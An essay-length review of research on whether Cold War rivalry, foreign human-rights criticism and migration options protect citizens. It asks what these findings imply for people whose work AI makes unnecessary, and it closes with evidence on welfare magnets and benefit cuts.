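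### Was there a welfare race?

Social spending in 18 long-standing members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, rose from 10.6% of GDP in 1960 to 21.5% in 1990. In *Guns and Butter*, Obinger and Schmitt (2011) tested whether competition with communism contributed to this rise, using yearly changes in social spending from 1961 to 1989 in 16 West European countries and five communist ones, including the Soviet Union.

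If the communist countries raised social spending by an average of 1% of national income in 1974, for example, the test is whether West European countries raised theirs in 1975 by more than their economic growth, employment, elderly population and existing spending would predict. The same test applies to the communist countries' response to the West. With both blocs taken together, spending did tend to rise in one after it had risen in the other.

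The result is much less clear for the West alone. Over the whole period, communist spending had no reliable effect on Western spending. There was a strong link in the 1970s but none in the 1960s, when the estimate was slightly negative. Obinger and Schmitt suggest that the rivalry was mainly military in the 1960s and moved to other areas once relations improved. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results.

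Communist governments probably had stronger reasons to respond. They could not claim to have won free elections, their people knew that Westerners were richer, and they were short of workers. About 3.6 million people, many of them young and skilled, left East Germany for the West before the Berlin Wall went up. Better benefits were one way to persuade such people to stay. On the communist side, therefore, rulers were competing for workers they needed.

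The Western results help somewhat to separate rivalry abroad from fear at home. If governments had raised benefits to prevent a revolution, the link should have been stronger in countries with large Communist parties. It was not, which favors rivalry between systems. But if rivalry was the cause, the link should have been stronger near the Iron Curtain, where people could most easily compare the two systems, and it was not reliably stronger there either. Both blocs may have responded to something the study did not measure, although Obinger and Schmitt checked that the oil crises and a common upward trend could not explain the result.

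A nearby communist rival was not enough to produce a generous welfare state in South Korea, though the country should have been an ideal place for a welfare race. *The Cold War and the welfare state in divided Korea and Germany* (Obinger and Lee, 2020) compares Korea with Germany, which the Cold War also split. South Korea did redistribute farmland around 1950, after the North had done so. But in 1990, after four decades beside a hostile communist state, it still spent less than 3% of GDP on public social programs. By 2022, long after it had become a democracy, the figure was about 15%.

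Another explanation for Western welfare states is the need for soldiers. An article in ScienceNordic by an editor of the book *Warfare and Welfare* reports that mass warfare almost always had a sizable positive effect on their development. Most West European countries kept conscription throughout the Cold War, so their governments had a military reason to care about young men's health and loyalty, in addition to competition with communism.

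### Soviet power and the rich

If elites feared communism, they might also have accepted lower incomes. In *A spectre has haunted the west*, Sant'Anna describes the socialist bloc as a check on inequality in the West. The study compares the richest 1%'s share of income in 18 OECD countries between 1960 and 2010. According to the economist Branko Milanovic in *Did socialism keep capitalism equal* (2015), the study measures the Soviet threat by dividing each country's military spending by the Soviet Union's and combining the result with the country's distance from Moscow. Finland, for example, had a small army and bordered the Soviet Union, so it counts as highly threatened. The analysis also allows for union membership, top tax rates and financial openness.

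Sant'Anna concludes that a stronger Soviet threat kept top incomes down. Sant'Anna measures the threat partly by distance from Moscow, which never changes, so much of the evidence has to come from the rise and fall of military spending. This makes the effect hard to isolate, because the Soviet collapse happened at about the same time as freer trade, weaker unions and new technology, all of which could have made the rich richer. Controlling for unions and tax rates may also hide part of the effect, if fear of communism was one reason governments tolerated strong unions and taxed the rich heavily.

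The timing is also a problem for the Cold War explanation, because the share of the top 1% in the United States and Britain began to climb around 1980, when the Soviet Union was still a formidable military power. Elites might have stopped seeing communism as an attractive alternative before they stopped fearing Soviet missiles, but a measure based on military spending could not show that.

*The Threat of Communism during Cold War* (Sant'Anna and Weller, 2019) instead compares inequality with revolutions and Soviet invasions around the world. This is a better approach because tax policy in Denmark is unlikely to have caused a revolution in a distant country, but such a revolution could have made Danish elites worry about their own workers, Soviet influence, or both.

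### After the Soviet Union

The end of the Cold War should show how much Western welfare had depended on rivalry with the Soviet Union. *Bringing the World Back In*, a study of the Truman administration, sets out two opposite expectations. Governments might spend more on welfare because they could spend less on weapons, or elites might lose interest in welfare because they no longer had a socialist alternative to fear.

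Total public social spending rose from an average of roughly 17% of GDP across OECD members in 1990 to 21% in 2022, according to OECD figures. Much of the increase paid for pensions and health care in aging populations, so each person did not necessarily receive more. Still, if governments had supported old people only to compete with communism, they could have let pensions shrink as the number of pensioners grew.

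Coverage also widened in some places. The share of Americans without health insurance roughly halved after the 2010 health reform. Civil rights laws lasted as well, though less securely. The Senate renewed the Voting Rights Act 98 to 0 in 2006, but the Supreme Court disabled one of its main provisions in 2013 and has narrowed it further since.

Working-age people without jobs did worse, and not only in the American welfare reform of 1996. Sweden cut unemployment benefits from 90% of previous earnings to 80% in 1993, during a severe recession. In 2005 Germany replaced earnings-related support for the long-term unemployed with a flat, means-tested payment. These cuts fit the idea that governments became less generous once they had no rival to outdo, but recessions, budget deficits and a wish to get people back to work explain them at least as well.

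The evidence on inequality is similarly mixed. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the income share of the richest 1% continued to rise in the United States but changed much less in France, although both countries had lost the same rival. Finland fits the thesis better, because inequality there rose sharply in the late 1990s, soon after the collapse of its powerful neighbor. But Finland had also begun taxing capital income at a low flat rate in 1993, which is the usual explanation for the rise in top incomes.

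The thesis therefore does not explain welfare states as a whole, but it may be partly right about benefits for people out of work, which matter most to idle citizens. Many European countries also ended conscription after 1991, so large welfare states survived the loss of both a communist rival and the need for mass armies. These states still needed workers and taxpayers, and voters could still punish a government for cutting pensions.

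### What the United States and China compete over

The Soviet Union claimed to have abolished unemployment, so unemployment in America was useful to its propaganda. China makes no such promise, and in a 2021 article on "common prosperity," Xi Jinping warned against a "welfarism" that supports lazy people. In 2025, China's minimum pension for rural and other residents outside the main employment-based system was 143 yuan a month, or about $20, so an American without work would have little reason to envy it.

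Official plans for AI mostly concern technology and power. The US government's July 2025 plan, *Winning the Race*, focused on faster innovation, infrastructure such as data centers, and leadership abroad. It proposed retraining for workers displaced by AI but had no plan to support people who might have no work to go to. China's "AI Plus" plan, published the following month, listed public well-being among its six areas, alongside science, industry, consumption, government and international cooperation. Its best-known targets were for how widely people and companies would use AI.

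The United States and China still criticize each other's treatment of citizens. China publishes a yearly report on human rights in the United States that covers poverty, homelessness and gun violence. In a 2021 Pew Research Center survey of 16 other advanced economies, a median of 66% rated American health care below average or worse, while 72% rated American technology above average or better. The United States can evidently keep a good reputation for technology despite a poor one for health care.

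American politicians have not acted as though this does them much harm. In July 2025, the same month as the AI plan, Congress passed a law that made health coverage depend more on work, while the government was racing to build machines that could do the work instead. The law will require many adults on Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, to work, study or volunteer for 80 hours a month. The rule takes effect nationwide by January 2027.

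## Does foreign criticism protect neglected citizens?

Rival governments criticize how a country treats its people, and so do groups such as Amnesty International, which criticize allies and enemies alike. If these groups' campaigns changed what governments did, citizens without work might have defenders abroad even when no rival state was competing for the world's approval.

### How outside pressure is supposed to work

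In *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), the political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink described how people whose government ignores them can get help from other countries. A local group sends information to allies abroad, who persuade their own governments, or a body such as the United Nations, to press the government that ignored the group. Keck and Sikkink called this a boomerang, because the complaint leaves the country and comes back with more force. In the 1970s, for example, Argentine families and exiles told foreign campaigners about people the military regime had made disappear, and in 1977 the United States reduced its military aid to Argentina.

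A ruler who doesn't need some citizens' work may still need aid, trade or weapons from foreigners who take up those citizens' complaints. In principle, the foreigners could give these citizens leverage they do not have themselves.

Thomas Risse, Stephen Ropp and Sikkink extended this into a spiral model in *The Power of Human Rights* (1999). At first a government represses its critics, and few outsiders notice. When campaigners abroad publicize the abuse, the government denies it and tells them not to interfere. If the pressure continues, it makes concessions it considers minor, such as releasing a few prisoners. These make it easier for local groups to organize, and the government starts arguing about whether it broke the rules instead of whether the rules apply. It may then sign treaties and change its laws, and eventually follow them out of habit. A government can stall at any stage, especially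 if its critics lose interest.

### What governments do after criticism

In *Sticks and Stones*, Hafner-Burton tested whether public criticism reduced human rights abuses in 145 countries between 1975 and 2000. For each year, she counted how many of three kinds of critic had targeted a country: Amnesty International, the Western news magazines *Newsweek* and *The Economist*, and the UN Commission on Human Rights. She then looked at abuses the following year, allowing for earlier abuses, national income, war and whether the country was a democracy.

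Governments did not clearly reduce killing, torture, disappearances or political imprisonment after criticism, and torture and disappearances tended to rise. Political rights, such as fair elections, may have improved slightly, but in the main estimate the improvement is too small to distinguish from chance. When Hafner-Burton accounted for how politics affects which governments are criticized, each additional kind of critic reduced violations by about 0.12 points on a scale of 0 to 6, but this result is also statistically weak.

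One explanation is that it is easier for a president to pass an election law than to control every prison guard. Another is that some rulers hold the elections foreigners demand and then use violence to win them. During Zimbabwe's 2008 election, supporters of President Robert Mugabe beat and tortured opponents until his main rival withdrew.

Critics may also choose countries where things are already getting worse, so some of the later violence might have happened anyway. Hafner-Burton tried to correct for this, but the correction worked less well for violence than for political rights. However, Krain's *J'Accuse! Does Naming and Shaming Perpetrators Reduce the Severity of Genocides* (2012) found that criticism made mass killings less severe between 1976 and 2008. Franklin's *Shame on You* (2008) examined 873 protests and other challenges to governments in seven Latin American countries, and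 found that governments used less repression after criticism.

Criticism from human rights organizations may need support from others to work. Murdie and Davis summarize their study, *Shaming and Blaming*, in OpenGlobalRights' *Shaming and blaming*. They used Reuters news reports to record what more than 400 human rights organizations said about roughly 130 governments from 1992 to 2004. Criticism by itself had no measurable effect. It reduced state violence when the country had many rights groups of its own, or when foreign governments, international bodies or prominent individuals joined in. The outside pressure mattered more, and could succeed even where no rights group could work inside the country.

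That is good news for people whose government has banned their organizations, but it also makes them dependent on foreign governments that have their own reasons for speaking or keeping quiet. Snyder (2019) considers the evidence for shaming tenuous at best, and gives the Trump administration's separation of migrant children from their parents as a case where enormous criticism achieved little. This is a bit harsh, because Trump ordered an end to most separations in June 2018, within weeks of the outcry. But Americans were angry too, so foreign critics probably deserve only a small part of the credit.

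### Treaties and the people who use them

Simmons (2012), in *Reflections on Mobilizing for Human Rights*, agrees with skeptics that no state has much interest in enforcing rights inside another. Simmons argues that treaties work mainly because local people use them to make demands on a government that has signed, and that how hard people try depends on what they could gain and their chance of getting it.

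Suppose a group will organize a campaign only if the expected benefit is more than 10. In a stable democracy, the group already has most of its rights, so success might be worth only 10, and a 50% chance of success gives an expected benefit of 5. In a stable dictatorship, success might be worth 100, but a 2% chance gives an expected benefit of only 2. In a country whose political system is changing, success might be worth 60, and a 30% chance gives an expected benefit of 18, so only there will the group organize. Simmons therefore expects treaties to do the most good in countries whose political future is unsettled, and calls the overall evidence that they matter "pretty compelling."

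Hafner-Burton, however, found that countries that had ratified the Convention Against Torture were more likely than others to kill more of their citizens after being criticized. Both findings could be true if treaties help where people can organize but do little elsewhere.

Idle citizens in a rich democracy would start in the first group. They might see little reason to organize until they had lost something important, and by then they might be less likely to succeed. Their best opportunity would come in between, while the rules for an economy with little human work were still in dispute.

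Simmons also surveyed opinion leaders in the United States and Colombia to test how much people care that their government has ratified a treaty. Respondents were asked whether the government should follow rules against psychological abuse of detainees. Half of them also read that their country had ratified a treaty outlawing such abuse. The results suggest that people who know about a commitment hold their government to it. Americans could not point to such a commitment on food or housing, because the United States signed the main treaty on economic and social rights in 1977 but has never ratified it.

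### Why rivals make poor critics

According to Terman's *The Geopolitics of Shaming*, governments criticize their enemies more readily and more harshly than their friends. They may believe in the right at stake, but they may also want to look good or to damage the other country's reputation. The target might comply, make excuses or openly defy them, depending largely on who is criticizing it. Unlike a friend, an enemy has no relationship to protect and no influence to use, and a leader who stands up to an enemy may become more popular at home.

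Aloisi (2024), in a review of Terman's *The Geopolitics of Shaming*, describes several of the book's cases. Before the 2014 Winter Olympics, Russia passed a law against homosexual "propaganda," and Western protests helped Vladimir Putin present himself as the defender of national values. By contrast, Saudi Arabia released some political prisoners after the United States, its ally, criticized the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi. Terman thinks further American pressure would have brought more reforms. That is plausible, but the United States had too much at stake in the alliance to press harder.

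Foreign support can also hurt the local groups on which the boomerang depends. In 2002 a Nigerian court sentenced Amina Lawal to death by stoning for adultery. An international campaign to save her circulated inaccurate information about the case. Nigerian activists faced retaliation for their supposed part in insulting the country, and they asked the foreign campaigners to stop. An appeals court acquitted Lawal in 2003.

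The rival state with the strongest motive to expose how a government treats its idle citizens is also the one that government will find easiest to dismiss. This makes competition between states for standing less likely to protect those citizens. American officials acted on Soviet criticism of racism in the United States, but partly because friendly countries were repeating it.

Poverty might be an exception. In the UN's Universal Periodic Review, governments question each member state about its human rights record every four to five years and make recommendations. In *Punishment and Politicization in the International Human Rights Regime*, Terman and Byun (2021) found that states use these sessions to criticize rivals on matters that threaten the target government's power and legitimacy, and raise safer subjects with friends. Help for the poor is usually a safer subject than election fraud,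 so some of the criticism on behalf of idle citizens might come from friendly states, which are best placed to influence their government. However, a government can also accept a safe recommendation without doing much about it.

### Neglect is harder to expose than torture

In 2004 Kenneth Roth, then head of Human Rights Watch, argued that groups like his were effective when they could identify a violation, a violator and a remedy. All three are usually clear in cases of torture. If a baby dies because a clinic has no nurse, the health ministry can blame the finance ministry, which can blame the country's creditors or its poverty. The remedy may be a different budget, which foreigners have no special authority to write.

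The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights requires governments to achieve the rights it lists progressively, to the maximum of their available resources. A poor government can therefore let people go hungry and still argue that it is doing its best. A government that AI had made rich would have a much weaker excuse, so critics could more easily call the same hunger a violation.

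Most research on shaming would not detect neglect. In Hafner-Burton's data, a government that held fair elections and tortured nobody would get a perfect score even if unemployed people were sleeping in the street.

The most relevant test concerns women. *Women's rights INGO shaming and the government respect for women's rights* (Murdie and Peksen, 2015) covers more than 1,500 international women's organizations between 1991 and 2005. Criticism from these organizations tended to improve women's economic and social rights but had no visible effect on their political rights. Murdie and Peksen infer that governments give way more readily on rights that do not threaten their power.

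Women's economic rights don't threaten a government, and neither would food and housing for idle citizens, so the evidence on those rights is some of the better evidence that foreign criticism could protect such citizens. But women's economic rights are largely about jobs and pay, and a country that lets more women work produces more. A ban on discrimination also costs the treasury very little. Campaigns over migrant labor in the Gulf raise the same doubt, because the workers are indispensable. Simmons also tested child immunization, which is closer to the case of idle citizens because infants do no work, though their government may expect them to work later.

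### When the UN reported on poverty in rich countries

Philip Alston, a law professor who was then the UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty, visited the United States in December 2017 and Britain in November 2018. Special rapporteurs are unpaid experts who investigate and publish but cannot compel anyone to act. Both countries were wealthy democracies with a free press and many local charities, so conditions for the boomerang were nearly ideal.

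Alston reported that about 40 million Americans lived in poverty, 18.5 million of them in extreme poverty. Nikki Haley, the US ambassador to the UN, answered that it was "patently ridiculous" for the UN to examine poverty in America. No later change in policy can reasonably be traced to the report. The largest improvement came in 2021, when Congress raised the child tax credit in response to the pandemic. For that year, even parents who earned nothing received the full credit. Child poverty, counting taxes and benefits, fell to 5.2%. Congress let the change lapse, and the rate rose to 12.4% in 2022.

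In Britain, Alston criticized the two-child limit, which stopped most low-income parents from claiming certain benefits for a third or later child. The government called his final report "barely believable." Charities and many Labour members of Parliament campaigned for years to abolish the limit, and Labour suspended seven of those members in July 2024 for voting to end it. In its November 2025 budget, the Labour government announced that it would abolish the limit from April 2026. The campaigners could quote Alston, but they would probably have won without him. They were also speaking for working families, since more than half of the affected families had a parent in work.

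### Fewer critics by 2026

The United States took part in its periodic reviews in 2010, 2015 and 2020, the last under Trump. In 2025 it left the UN Human Rights Council, which runs the reviews, and missed its own review that November. The Council gave it another year, but it did not attend on November 10, 2026 either. Human Rights Watch called this record unprecedented in *US Failure to Undergo UN Rights Review Should Not be Tolerated* (2026). According to NDTV, the only other country to miss a scheduled review was Israel, in 2013.

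ABC News' *The US to become first nation to fully shun a UN Human* (2026) reports that a State Department spokesperson called the UN Human Rights Council an "irredeemable body" that fails to condemn the worst violators. The Council has no way to make the United States attend. Xinhua's *U.S. skips UN human rights review for second time* (2026) reports that the Council postponed the review to January 2027, while EconoTimes' *U.S. Skips U.N. Human Rights Review for Second Straight Year* (2026) reports only that the Council put off deciding how to respond until early 2027.

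After the first US absence, China's representative complained of Washington's "lack of respect" for the process. This is a kind of competition for standing, but China was criticizing how the United States treated the UN, and it can do that without treating its own poor any better.

The American withdrawal matters at least as much for people in other countries. According to C-Fam, a conservative advocacy group, the United States has not contributed to reviews of other governments since Trump's second inauguration in January 2025. The State Department also cut its yearly reports on human rights abroad to a fraction of their former length. Campaigners had long quoted these reports. Hafner-Burton's measure of state violence also came from them, so the cuts will make it harder to find out whether outside pressure still works.

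Foreign aid is falling too. The United States canceled most of its foreign aid agency's programs in 2025, and Britain plans to reduce aid from 0.5% of national income to 0.3% by 2027. Just Security's *Universal Periodic Review* page links the donors' cuts to greater risks for human rights defenders. Many groups in poor countries depend on foreign grants, and governments that receive less aid have less to lose by ignoring the donor. Murdie and Davis found that criticism worked when local groups or foreign governments supported it, and both kinds of support are now weaker. Charities in rich countries depend more on donors at home, so idle citizens there would lose less from the cuts.

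Governments that depend on a few countries for AI may become even more cautious about criticizing them. Terman notes that many Muslim countries, especially in Africa, have kept quiet about China's persecution of the Uighurs because of Chinese investment and influence. A government that ran its hospitals and tax offices on American or Chinese AI systems would have a similar reason to keep quiet about how the country supplying them treated its unemployed.

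## Who can leave, and who is let in

Citizens who get no help from their own government or from foreign critics might still move somewhere better. But the threat of leaving restrains a government only if it would lose something when they left, and they can leave only if another country will let them in.

### What a departure costs the government

Suppose a worker pays 15,000 a year in tax and the government spends 10,000 a year on her. If she leaves, the government loses 5,000 a year. If a citizen who receives the same services but pays no tax leaves, the government saves 10,000 a year.

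This difference matters most when a government is thinking of treating people worse. If it cuts the worker's services by 2,000, it gains 2,000 if she stays but loses 5,000 if she leaves, so the cut pays only if the chance of her leaving is below about 29%. If it makes the same cut for the idle citizen, it gains 2,000 if he stays and 10,000 if he leaves, so his threat to leave makes the cut more attractive.

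The savings would be smaller, because some of the 10,000 pays for services like roads and defense, which cost about the same after one person leaves. If those services account for 4,000, his departure saves only 6,000 and hers costs 9,000. Relatives could matter more. If his sister contributed a net 15,000 a year and would follow him abroad, the government would lose money by driving him out. And a government that AI had made very rich might not care about 10,000 either way.

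### East Germany's workers and pensioners

East Germany built the Berlin Wall to keep its workers in. It did not need pensioners, though, and from 1964 it let them visit relatives in the West and did little to stop those who wanted to stay there. A pensioner who stayed in the West no longer needed an East German pension or apartment.

East Germany earned money from some departures. Between 1963 and 1989, West Germany paid it to release about 33,000 political prisoners. In later years the usual price was nearly 96,000 marks per prisoner, which East Germany justified partly by what it had spent on their education.

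In *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic*, Hirschman (1993) asks why emigration, which had long weakened protest in East Germany, helped bring down the regime in 1989. For decades the most discontented East Germans had tried to leave, and the government had expelled some of the others. Polish dissidents had no equivalent of West Germany to move to, so they stayed and organized. But in 1989 so many East Germans left, and so publicly, that those who wanted to stay began to protest too. In Leipzig, some demonstrators shouted "We want out," and others answered "We're staying here."

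Too much emigration could still weaken protest. *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany* (Pfaff, 2006) examines how departures affected protest in different places. Some departures encouraged protest by showing people that others were unhappy too, but a town that lost too many people also lost friends and colleagues who might have marched together.

About 340,000 people left East Germany in 1989. Many were young workers, and hospitals and factories soon ran short of staff, so the case does not show that an exodus of people whose work was not needed would have threatened the regime as much. Pensioners had been able to leave for 25 years without endangering it. But they had left a few at a time, with permission, and a sudden crowd of pensioners at a foreign embassy would have embarrassed the regime much more.

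### When a government wants people to leave

In April 1980 about 10,000 Cubans crowded into the grounds of the Peruvian embassy in Havana after Fidel Castro withdrew its guards. Castro then opened the port of Mariel to boats from Florida, and about 125,000 people, whom he called scum, left within six months. Cuban Americans came on the boats to fetch their relatives, and Cuban officials made some boats take prisoners and psychiatric patients as well.

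Most of the emigrants were ordinary working people. The United States later listed about 2,700 of them, roughly 2%, for return to Cuba because of crimes or mental illness. Castro evidently cared more about getting rid of discontented people than keeping their labor. Cuba has been much less willing to lose its doctors. In 2015 it again required many medical specialists to get permission before traveling abroad.

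Mariel also gave Castro some leverage over the United States, which struggled to receive so many people at once. In *Weapons of Mass Migration* (2010), the political scientist Kelly Greenhill describes how governments pressure other countries by sending them migrants or threatening to. A government with many idle citizens could do the same, and it would hold the bargaining power rather than the migrants.

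Hirschman had seen a much worse case himself in Germany, which he left as a student in 1933, when the Nazis were driving Jews out of public life. Heins (2020) quotes his later recollection that most young Jews emigrated and left a badly weakened community behind, though he thought effective protest was impossible whether people stayed or left. The Nazis wanted Jews to go, however useful their skills, and took much of their property when they did.

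By then the main difficulty was finding a country that would admit them. In July 1938 delegates from 32 countries met at Évian in France to discuss the refugees, and nearly all declined to take many more. The Dominican dictator Rafael Trujillo offered to admit up to 100,000, partly because he wanted white settlers and partly to repair his reputation abroad, since his soldiers had massacred thousands of Haitians the year before. His offer helped very few of the people who needed to leave, as fewer than a thousand refugees ever settled there.

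### Many applicants, few places

The United Nations counted 304 million international migrants in 2024, or 3.7% of the world's population, up from 2.9% in 1990. Ray and Pugliese report in *Desire to Move Permanently to U.S. at New Low* that 15% of adults in Gallup's 2025 surveys said they would like to settle permanently in another country. That is an estimated 900 million people, though many of them have no plans to go.

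Rich countries therefore have far more potential immigrants than they want to admit. They compete only for the few whom several countries want, and have no reason to offer better terms to most of the others. Citizens of rich countries whose work is no longer needed would join the many people already seeking admission elsewhere.

### Selecting for skill

Canada introduced a points system in 1967 to select immigrants by characteristics such as education, age and language. Under its 2025 scoring, a single applicant in her twenties got 110 points for age, and one aged 45 or older got none. A master's degree was worth 135 points and a high school diploma 30. These characteristics help predict how much tax an immigrant will pay over her lifetime.

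Other countries look at the salary directly. From July 2025, Britain's main work visa required at least £41,700 a year for most jobs. European Union citizens can move between countries more easily than almost anyone else, but after three months in another member country, those who are not working, looking for work or studying generally need health insurance and enough money to live on.

In *The Race for Talent* (2006), the legal scholar Ayelet Shachar describes how governments copied one another's policies for skilled migrants because each feared losing them to the others. These governments competed for residents much as Turgot had hoped, but only for those with valuable skills.

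The H-1B visa, which lets US employers hire skilled foreigners, is one of several programs created to address particular labor shortages, according to Bloomberg's *How Trump's H-1B Overhaul Is Changing US Skilled Immigration* (2026). When there are too many applicants, the government holds a lottery. Since February 2026, under the Department of Homeland Security's *Weighted Selection Process for Registrants and Petitioners* (2025), applicants at the highest of four wage levels get four entries and those at the lowest get one. If equal numbers applied at each level, the first place would go to someone at the top level 40% of the time and to someone at the bottom level 10% of the time. Each level is relative to wages in the same occupation and area, so a senior librarian can have a better chance than a junior engineer who earns more.

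Donald Trump also ordered a $100,000 fee for new H-1B workers from abroad in September 2025. A federal judge struck it down in June 2026 as an unlawful tax, and an appeals court refused to suspend that ruling (Raymond, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*). Trump still extended the order for another year that September (Pavithran, *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee order*). The Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) proposes a separate fee of $103,265 to help pay for the immigration system, which would add more than $34,000 a year to the cost of employing someone on a three-year visa.

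These measures seem to have discouraged employers. IANS's *US report flags sweeping H-1B restrictions* (2026) describes a report to Congress on the first eight months of the original fee. The report to Congress found that employers exempt from the yearly visa limit, such as universities, filed 91% fewer initial petitions for workers abroad.

The most accomplished applicants have had trouble too. The United States has a visa for people of "extraordinary ability," such as winners of Olympic medals or Pulitzer Prizes. Its approval rate fell from 75% near the end of Joe Biden's presidency to 32% by mid-2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Visa category that paved Melania’s path to US citizenship sees ‘huge decline’* (2026). So ability does not guarantee entry. Ray and Pugliese estimate that 134 million people would still choose the United States over any other country, so it can turn away many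 talented applicants before it runs short of them.

### Buying a way in

People without unusual skills can sometimes pay instead. The US "gold card" offers residency for $1 million plus a $15,000 processing fee, or $2 million if a company pays for an employee, according to Miller Mayer's *Trump Gold Card* (2026). The news site NOTUS reports that successful applicants receive visas from existing categories for skilled people, including the extraordinary-ability visa, so a large enough gift can count as evidence of talent.

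Sales of Trump's $1 million "gold card" have been slow. In December 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the program had raised $1.3 billion within days. But in April 2026 he told Congress that it had approved one person, though hundreds more were waiting (Bedayn, 2026, *Only one person has been granted Trump’s $1 million ‘gold card’*).

Some countries sell citizenship itself. St. Kitts and Nevis began doing so in 1984, and in *The Golden Passport* (2023) the sociologist Kristin Surak describes how the trade grew into a worldwide industry. Many buyers are wealthy people from countries such as China and Russia who never intend to live in the country that sells them a passport. They want to travel more easily and to have somewhere to go if their own government turns against them. Citizenship sales therefore give some protection against bad rulers, but mainly to people who are already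 rich.

Selling citizenship may even weaken the position of ordinary citizens in the countries that do it. Dominica's government has received a large part of its revenue this way. Like oil income, this money requires little work from the population, although a small country still has to keep larger countries willing to admit its passport holders.

In April 2025 the European Union's highest court stopped Malta from selling citizenship. Foreigners could get it by paying €600,000 after three years of residence or €750,000 after one, plus some smaller expenses. A Maltese passport lets its holder live anywhere in the EU, so Malta was also selling access to 26 other countries. The court ruled that Malta had turned citizenship into a commercial transaction. That July, Malta changed its law to grant citizenship for exceptional contributions instead. The ruling limits competition among EU members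 for rich people, but it leaves them free to offer residence permits to investors.

### If skills lose their price

If AI did most skilled work, salary thresholds for visas would exclude nearly everyone, because few jobs would pay enough. Governments could lower the thresholds, but they would have little reason to if employers no longer needed foreign workers. They would also have little reason to award points for a degree once degrees no longer predicted how much tax someone would pay. Governments would still want to admit wealthy people, owners of AI companies, and perhaps a few people with fame or rare skills.

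The American restrictions of 2026 are not clear evidence that this has begun. The Trump administration said it imposed the $100,000 fee because companies were replacing Americans with cheaper foreign workers. That complaint is old and has little to do with AI, but job losses from AI would make it more popular.

Citizens of a country rich in AI would also have a new reason to keep others out. Suppose a country earns 1 billion a year from AI and divides it equally among its 100,000 citizens, so that each gets 10,000. If another 25,000 people become citizens, each gets 8,000. Immigrants who work can add to a country's income, but immigrants whose work is worth nothing would only reduce each citizen's share. In *The Birthright Lottery* (2009), Shachar compares citizenship in a rich country to inherited property. The comparison would fit even better if citizenship entitled people to an income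 without work.

### Admission for other reasons

States admit many people whose work and wealth they do not need. Relatives of people already in the country made up about 43% of new permanent migrants to OECD countries in 2023, more than any other group. But governments admit them largely because citizens and residents want their families with them, and those sponsors often need work or wealth themselves. A British citizen usually needs an income of at least £29,000, or substantial savings, to bring in a foreign husband or wife.

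Some states seek people with a particular ancestry. Israel gives Jews and many of their relatives the right to settle, and it took in about a million people from the former Soviet Union after 1989, including many pensioners. The pensioners were unlikely to work or fight, but they added to the country's Jewish population, and many came with younger relatives who could work and fight. Such policies help only people with the right ancestry, and governments can change the rules. In 2025 Italy limited automatic citizenship by descent mostly to people with an Italian parent or grandparent.

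Refuge depends even less on a person's usefulness. According to the United Nations, there were 36.9 million refugees and another 8.4 million asylum seekers at the end of 2024. But the 1951 Refugee Convention protects people who fear persecution for reasons such as race, religion or political opinion. Idle citizens whose government simply let them live in poverty would usually not qualify.

During the Cold War, the United States welcomed Cubans partly because their departure embarrassed a communist government. It has since become much less generous. IBTimes UK's *Outrage Erupts as Trump Slashes Humanitarian Immigration to 50-Year Low* (2026) reports that most of the 7,500 humanitarian places went to white South Africans. In August the Trump administration was also preparing to revoke up to 200,000 business and tourist visas held by people who had sought asylum, according to Associated Press'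 *US set for largest mass visa revocation in history* (2026).

Most countries with shrinking populations are short of workers and taxpayers. Robots could fill much of that gap, so these countries may not want people whose work is no longer needed. A village that is losing its school, however, needs children. In 2017 the Swiss village of Albinen voted to offer newcomers 25,000 francs per adult and 10,000 per child. But the adults had to be under 45 and put at least 200,000 francs into a home there, which few people without an income could do.

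Tuvalu, a Pacific country of about 10,000 people threatened by rising seas, has secured better terms for its citizens. Under a treaty that took effect in 2024, Australia offers permanent residency to up to 280 Tuvaluans a year. It chooses them by lottery, doesn't require a job offer, and accepts people with disabilities and chronic illnesses. In return, Tuvalu must get Australia's agreement before making security arrangements with other countries. Australia values this because it is competing with China for influence in the Pacific. This is unusually good evidence for the hopeful view, since rivalry between states gave people a way out whether or not anyone needed their work. But Tuvalu's government had something valuable to trade, a say over its security arrangements, and used it to help its citizens leave.

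## Do generous benefits attract migrants and then get cut?

Critics of generous benefits often warn that they attract poor people from elsewhere, a claim known as the welfare magnet hypothesis. They also warn of a race to the bottom, in which governments cut benefits to keep those people away, each afraid of being more generous than its neighbors. Either claim could be true without the other, since people might move without any government reacting, and governments might cut benefits because they wrongly expect people to move.

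Brueckner, in *Welfare Reform and the Race to the Bottom*, explains why migration would make generous benefits more expensive. A state that pays 1,000 poor residents $10,000 a year each would spend another $1 million to raise the payment to $11,000 if nobody moved. If the increase also attracted 50 newcomers, they would cost a further $550,000, and taxpayers willing to spend $1 million more might not be willing to spend $1.55 million. Every state faces the same calculation, so all of them may pay less than they would if poor people stayed put. Brueckner adds that "race to the bottom" exaggerates the problem, because the theory predicts only that benefits will be lower than they would be without migration, not that they will fall to the minimum.

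### Do people move for benefits?

Immigrants can choose a state by its benefits more easily than most people, because they are moving anyway. *Immigration and Welfare Magnets* (Borjas 1999) found that immigrants on welfare were more likely to live in high-benefit American states, such as California, than other immigrants or people born in the United States. But California also had jobs and large immigrant communities, so this pattern does not show that people came for the benefits.

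Denmark has come closer to running an experiment. In July 2002 it cut cash benefits for new immigrants from outside the European Union and a few countries associated with it, by as much as half for married couples with children. These immigrants had to live in Denmark for seven years to get the full rate. A center-left government restored the benefits in 2012. A center-right government cut them again in 2015 and advertised the cut in Lebanese newspapers to reach refugees who might be thinking of coming.

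Agersnap, Jensen and Kleven (2019), in *The Welfare Magnet Hypothesis*, compared these immigrants with immigrants from inside the EU, whose benefits did not change. They estimate that the cut reduced net immigration by about 5,000 people a year, or 3.7% of the non-EU immigrants already in Denmark, and that restoring the benefits reversed the effect. The whole difference came from refugees and people joining relatives, while the number who came to work or study, and could not claim the benefits, did not fall. In the published version, Agersnap and colleagues (2020) give an elasticity of 1.3, meaning that a 10% cut in benefits would reduce net immigration by about 13%. They think Danish benefits affected whether an Afghan who had already left home chose Denmark or, say, Sweden, but did not persuade anyone to leave Afghanistan.

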